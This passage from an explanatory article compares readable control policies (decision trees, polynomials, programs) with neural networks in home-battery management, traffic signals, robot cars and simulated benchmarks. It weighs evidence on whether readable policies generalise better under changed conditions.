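- predictive control, which forecasts demand and recalculates the best plan every 15 minutes
- a reinforcement-learning network that continued to learn during the trial

The four houses had different batteries and solar panels, so the four controllers changed houses every day. Each of the 24 possible assignments of controllers to houses ran twice.

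The trees, two simple rules and predictive control had costs within 0.6% of each other, so the trees saved almost nothing compared with rules that anyone could write down. The network cost 25.5% more, but this doesn't show that trees are better than networks at the task, because the network was still in training. Its reward also left out the charge for the month's highest demand, which was part of the bill and of the trees' objective.

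The trees had the best safety record, exceeding the limit on the grid connection by 27.1 watt-hours in total, compared with 593.9 for the network. But every controller ran behind a safety program that corrected its commands every five seconds, so the trees did not achieve this alone. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a thesis that also describes the trial, explains that such tests expose problems that simulations miss. Predictive control, for example, lost money because of errors in the data it received from several sources.

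### Traffic signals and small robot cars

Traffic authorities have to understand and regulate the controllers they install. In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault and Hanna (2019) therefore trained a polynomial, a formula with adjustable coefficients, instead of a deep network. They report that it worked as well as a network and cut delays by up to 19.4% compared with a common type of signal that responds to detected vehicles. These results come from simulation, and Ault and Hanna hoped operators would approve the controller but did not test whether they would.

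In a demonstration for *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a decision tree also steered a small robot car among 13 others on a figure-of-eight course while a display showed the tree's decisions. The demonstration showed that the tree can run on the robot, but gave no failure rate.

### Do readable policies cope better with change?

A common argument for readable policies is that they cope better when conditions differ from those in training, as real conditions often do. A short program has little room to memorise the details of its training tasks. The best-known evidence comes from Verma and colleagues' work on simulated racing cars. One of their programs aims for a slightly higher engine speed near the centre of the track than elsewhere. Their programs drove more slowly than networks on the training tracks, but also completed laps on new tracks,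 where every network crashed.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they were slow. They trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

reward = β × speed along the track − speed across it − speed × distance from the centre.

The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. Suppose a car points straight along the track but is 0.6 units from the centre. With the original reward, each unit of speed earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, so the car should accelerate. With the cautious reward, each unit of speed earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 points, so it should slow down.

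The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. Percentages are the share of cautious networks that could complete the new track:

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
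| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Networks can therefore generalise here if the reward encourages caution. The percentages exclude networks that never learned the training track (17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg). Excluding them is reasonable because a designer would discard them anyway, but it leaves only four networks for the last two tracks.

Speed doesn't fully explain which controllers transferred, though. On G-Track-1, the program was faster than the cautious networks, yet it transferred to both new tracks in all three runs, while about a quarter of the networks failed on each. The reverse happened on Aalborg, where networks were faster than the program and always transferred.

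Inputs matter as well as rewards. In Karel, a set of grid tasks, earlier researchers trained programs and networks on small grids and tested them on grids of 100 × 100 cells. The programs could see only the neighbouring cells, while some of the networks saw the whole grid and failed completely on the large one. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the programs' local view plus its own last action, it scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five tasks on the large grid, compared with two for the programs.

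On a third benchmark, in which a car must leave a parking space, neither kind of policy was reliable. When the space became tighter, the networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' from 26% to 16%. The programs' smaller drop is weak evidence of robustness because their success rate was much lower to begin with. Their one clear advantage is that two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

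The home-battery trial also suggests that a readable policy can still perform worse when conditions change. In later simulations, Ruddick and colleagues found that more representative training data would have lowered the trees' costs.

### Tests that would still favour programs

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on tasks that need an exact, growing memory. Their example is a maze with few walls, where an agent cannot reach the goal by following one wall. To find the shortest path, it has to keep a list of the cells it has visited, and a larger maze needs a longer list. A program can keep a list of any length, but networks have difficulty learning to do so.

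In one experiment, a language model wrote and improved programs for a 20 × 20 maze. After 21 rounds, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. This program also solved every 100 × 100 maze in the test. A network with an internal memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on both sizes.

The comparison favours the program in two ways. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which an agent walking through a maze cannot do, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a standard textbook algorithm, so the language model had little to discover. A fairer test would require the program to move one cell at a time and use a task whose solution is not already well known.

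Similar doubts apply to newer results. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent read a simulator's source code and wrote a controller for it. The programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 simulated tasks. On a task that requires remembering an object seen earlier, the programs always succeeded, while the networks never reached 80% success in ten million steps. But the coding agent could read the rules that the networks had to discover, and real motors and buildings have no source code to read. The main tests also used new random starts of the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the programs would perform under changed conditions.

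A program can also be about as opaque as a network. For HalfCheetah, the coding agent wrote one that uses kernel regression, a statistical method, to predict each action from 10,000 recorded examples.

The argument about memory gives little support to ordinary decision trees, which have no loops and cannot store a list. A tree that solves a small maze therefore cannot extend its rule to a larger one. At most, a designer can give a tree its own last action as an extra input. Rajabpour and colleagues note that this would be enough for the parking task, where the car only has to alternate between moving forwards and backwards.
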